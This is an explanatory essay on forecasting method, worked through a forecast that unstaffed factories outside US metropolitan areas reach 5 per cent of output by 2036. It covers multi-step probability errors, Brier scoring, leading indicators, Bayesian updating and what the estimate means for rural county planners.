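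Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, blames three habits for the overly low probabilities people get when they split a scenario into steps and multiply. People forget that the probability of each later step should assume the earlier steps succeeded, they overlook other routes to the same result, and they avoid probabilities close to 0 or 1. The error from the last habit grows with the number of steps. Ten steps that each have a 98 per cent chance give 82 per cent overall, but if a cautious forecaster puts each at 90 per cent, the result is 35 per cent.

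Treating linked steps as independent can distort the estimate even more. Imagine two equally likely futures. In one, robots become cheap and reliable, and each of three steps has a 90 per cent chance of happening. In the other they don't, and each step has a 10 per cent chance. Each step then has a 50 per cent chance on average, and multiplying the averages gives 12.5 per cent. But the chance of all three steps happening is 72.9 per cent in the first future and 0.1 per cent in the second, so the true probability is 36.5 per cent. Multiplying the averages gives only about a third of that because it ignores that all three steps depend on whether robots become cheap and reliable.

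This matters for factories because progress that makes a plant capable would probably also make it cheaper, and a robot good enough to repair other robots would also help with remote sites. That is why the values in the table are conditional. But it's hard to imagine a surprising future and then revise everything else to match it, so 0.25 and 0.2 may still be somewhat low.

Forecasters can still split claims into steps. One reader replied to Yudkowsky that the top forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, did it all the time. Yudkowsky had criticised Jeff Kaufman for a long list of steps. By the time Kaufman answered in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), he had already made a new version without the steps he thought very likely to succeed. Using only a few steps, each with a real chance of failing, avoids most of the problem.

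### Checking the 4 per cent

One check is to estimate the probability of the whole claim directly. If new unstaffed plants outside metropolitan areas made 5 per cent of output, and all other production kept its present geographic pattern, the non-metropolitan share would rise from about 14 to 18 per cent. Since 2001 that share has never changed by more than about 1.5 points in ten years. Someone who looked only at this history might give the claim a probability of 1 or 2 per cent. Someone who expects AI to change factories as fast as it has changed programming might give it 10 per cent. The answer of 4 per cent is between these two estimates.

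The other check is to look for routes that the multiplication left out. The most important is that companies could refit plants already outside metropolitan areas until they need no workers, without moving any production. If refitting were the only route, and city plants were refitted at the same rate, unstaffed plants would have to make 36 per cent of all US output by 2036, which is hard to believe. A mixture of refits and new plants is more plausible.

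The values in the last column give a 16 per cent chance (0.8 × 0.25 × 0.8) that unstaffed plants are common but new ones outside metropolitan areas don't reach 5 per cent by themselves. If refits closed the gap in one of every 16 such cases, they would add 1 percentage point to the scenario's probability, for a total of 5 per cent.

The post *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* points out that this kind of addition can also go wrong, because a forecaster can push a probability up by listing many alternatives and slightly overestimating each. Five extra routes at 1 per cent each would have doubled the estimate here, and nobody could say with confidence whether any of them should have been 0.2 per cent instead. It's better to add only routes that someone can describe in detail and that don't overlap with the others.

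So 5 per cent is a reasonable forecast. Anything from 2 to 14 per cent would be defensible, and much higher figures would need evidence that doesn't exist yet.

### The Brier score

One event can't prove a 5 per cent forecast wrong, but forecasters can still score it, usually with the Brier score, named after the weather forecaster Glenn Brier. The score is the squared difference between the forecast, written as a number between 0 and 1, and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A lower score is better.

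| Forecast | Score if the claim fails | Score if it comes true | Average score if the true chance is 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1 | 0.0500 |
| 5% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 0.0475 |
| 13.7% | 0.0188 | 0.7448 | 0.0551 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.2500 |

A forecaster who says 50 per cent gets a Brier score of 0.25 whether or not the plants appear. One who says 5 per cent will almost certainly get a much better score, but will get a much worse one if the plants appear.

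The last column shows that a forecaster who believes the chance is 5 per cent gets the best average score by saying so. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a score like this because weather forecasters were giving forecasts that suited the scoring system instead of the ones they believed. His original version adds up the squared differences for both outcomes, rain and no rain, so it runs from 0 to 2 and gives twice the figures in the table.

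He also showed how to compare a forecaster with a base rate. In his example it rained on three of ten occasions, and the forecasts scored 0.19 on his scale. Forecasting a 30 per cent chance of rain every time would have scored 0.42, so the forecaster had some skill at telling wet days from dry ones.

The table also shows a weakness in scoring a single claim. Saying 0 per cent is only slightly worse on average than saying 5, so we learn almost nothing about who is the better forecaster. People normally average the score over many forecasts, as Kolassa explains in a 2025 introduction to the method. If a forecaster gave 5 per cent to each of 20 separate claims like this one, about one should come true, and the average score would then be 0.0475. If four came true, the average would be 0.1825, and the forecaster should conclude that 5 per cent was too low.

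### Signs to watch

The signs in this table would appear before 2037, so forecasters can use them to check earlier whether the forecast is on track. The levels are judgments, and their main purpose is to stop a forecaster from deciding afterwards what counts as big news.

| Sign | Where to look | Level that should change the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Unattended running | Entry logs from plants that assemble several products, checked by an outsider | Three plants run for 30 days with nobody entering, by 2030 |
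| Robot sales | Yearly count by the International Federation of Robotics | More than 1 million installed worldwide in 2028 |
| New plants per county | Census Bureau and Labor Department counts of workplaces | Rural counties gain plants at twice the metropolitan rate for three years |
| Workers per plant | The same counts, divided into jobs | Down by a quarter in rural counties within five years, while output holds steady |
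| Rural share of output | BEA county figures, added up | Above 16 per cent by 2031 |
| Rural grid connections | Utilities' and grid operators' lists of large new customers | 2 gigawatts under contract for factories outside metropolitan areas by 2031 |

A level that would justify raising the estimate should be well above what people already expect. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* reports that firms installed 542,000 industrial robots in 2024 and that the International Federation of Robotics expects more than 700,000 in 2028, so reaching 700,000 would be no reason to raise the estimate. Even a million would be only moderate evidence about rural America, because most of these machines are ordinary robots in staffed factories and 54 per cent of the 2024 installations were in China.

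Changes in single counties are nearly useless as signs of whether the scenario is coming true. According to BEA's *GDP by County* (2026), output in 2024 rose by 76.6 per cent in Carter County, Montana, and fell by 46.3 per cent in Baca County, Colorado. In a small economy, one business opening or one bad harvest can cause such a change. Gowder had to cap the colour scale at 200 per cent on his map of manufacturing jobs and workplaces from 2015 to 2024 because some counties had grown by more than that.

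The average number of workers per plant can also mislead because it falls when large old plants close, even if no robots have been installed. The sign therefore requires steady output as well.

The figure for grid connections comes from a rough calculation. American industry uses about 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year. Five per cent of that is 50 terawatt-hours, or nearly 6 gigawatts running continuously. Plants that open by 2036 would need power contracts some years earlier, so 2 gigawatts contracted by 2031 would put the claim roughly on schedule. The count should exclude data centres, because their demand would be large enough to hide that of the industrial plants.

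Good news about a link that already has a high probability can't raise the forecast much. If capability, now at 80 per cent, became certain, the forecast would rise only from 5 per cent to about 6 (5 divided by 0.8). Even an impressive robot demonstration should therefore change the forecast less than a list of factories waiting for rural substations.

### One update

Suppose that at the end of 2031 the grid lists show 2 gigawatts of contracts for factories outside metropolitan areas. The forecaster needs two more estimates and should write them down in 2026.

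The first is how likely this sign would be if the claim were going to come true, say 60 per cent. It wouldn't be certain, because some plants might run on their own solar power and others might be refits with existing connections. The second is how likely the sign would be if the claim were going to fail, say 10 per cent. It could still appear then, perhaps because ordinary staffed factories had ordered the power.

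In 1,000 cases like this one, a starting probability of 5 per cent means that the claim comes true in 50, and the sign appears in 30 of those. The claim fails in the other 950, and the sign appears in 95 of those. Of the 125 cases with the sign, 30 end with the claim coming true, so the estimate after seeing the sign is 24 per cent.

If the sign hasn't appeared by then, the claim comes true in 20 of the remaining 875 cases, and the estimate falls to 2.3 per cent. Forecasters easily forget to lower the estimate, because the absence of a sign rarely makes the news. The estimate rises to 24 per cent one time in eight and falls to 2.3 per cent the other seven, which averages to the original 5 per cent. The average should always match the current estimate, so a forecaster who expects, on average, to raise an estimate later should raise it now.

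If the rural share of output also passed 16 per cent that year, the forecaster couldn't give this second sign the same weight as the first, because both might come from the same few new plants.

It also helps to keep dated records. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the typical expert's date for human-level machine intelligence moved from 2061 in a survey published in 2018 to 2047 in one from 2023. When different people answer each time, it's hard to know how much of such a change comes from people changing their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute therefore repeatedly questions the same panel. A state government could ask the same ten people about the six signs once a year.

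### When the chance is small and the town is small too

The 5 per cent figure is for the country as a whole, so it doesn't justify a planner in a rural county either ignoring the subject or seeing a chance to transform the town.

If the claim comes true and the 1,500 plants cluster in groups of five, they will be in 300 of the 1,958 rural counties, or 15 per cent. With a 5 per cent chance of the claim coming true, a typical county's chance of getting a plant this way is 5 per cent × 15 per cent, or a little under 1 per cent. A few plants would open even if the claim failed, so 2 per cent might be a fair estimate of the county's overall chance.

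Suppose too that a plant would bring the county $100 million in taxes over its life, and needs an industrial park that costs $20 million. With a 2 per cent chance of a plant, building the park now has an expected return of $2 million, a tenth of its cost. Even if the chance were 20 per cent, the county would only expect to break even. If no plant came, the loss might force the county to close a school.

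Smaller steps can be worthwhile. For $100,000 the county could survey a site, ask the utility how long a large connection would take, and have a lawyer draft the tax agreement. If that raised its chance of getting the factory from 2 to 3 per cent, the extra point would be worth $800,000, because the county would build the park only after a company had signed. Projects that are useful even without a factory, such as a stronger power line that the hospital needs anyway, are better still.

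The planner should also ask residents early, because people oppose other buildings as well as data centres. Heatmap's *Factories Are Becoming More Like Data Centers* (2026) describes a planned solar-component factory in Fort Mill, South Carolina, where residents objected to the power and water it would use and the chemicals it might store. The legal dispute over its zoning began in May 2024 and was still going on in January 2026.

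For many counties, the risk matters more than the opportunity. Manufacturing is the dominant industry in 495 of the rural counties on the Department of Agriculture's list. If refits left their plants unstaffed, the national claim would come closer to being true and local jobs would fall. A small chance of a gain doesn't justify a bet the town can't afford to lose. Cheap insurance can still be worth buying when a serious loss is unlikely, which is why people insure their houses against fire.

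Here the insurance would be to offer training that isn't tied to one employer and to try to attract other kinds of business. There would probably be time to do both. The USDA found that rural areas had 21 per cent fewer manufacturing jobs in 2015 than in 2001, while their total employment grew by almost 7 per cent. In the robot study that found no fall in total employment, factories made much of the adjustment by hiring fewer young people, and they dismissed few workers immediately. A planner who wants an early warning could ask the local plant each year how many school leavers it hired.
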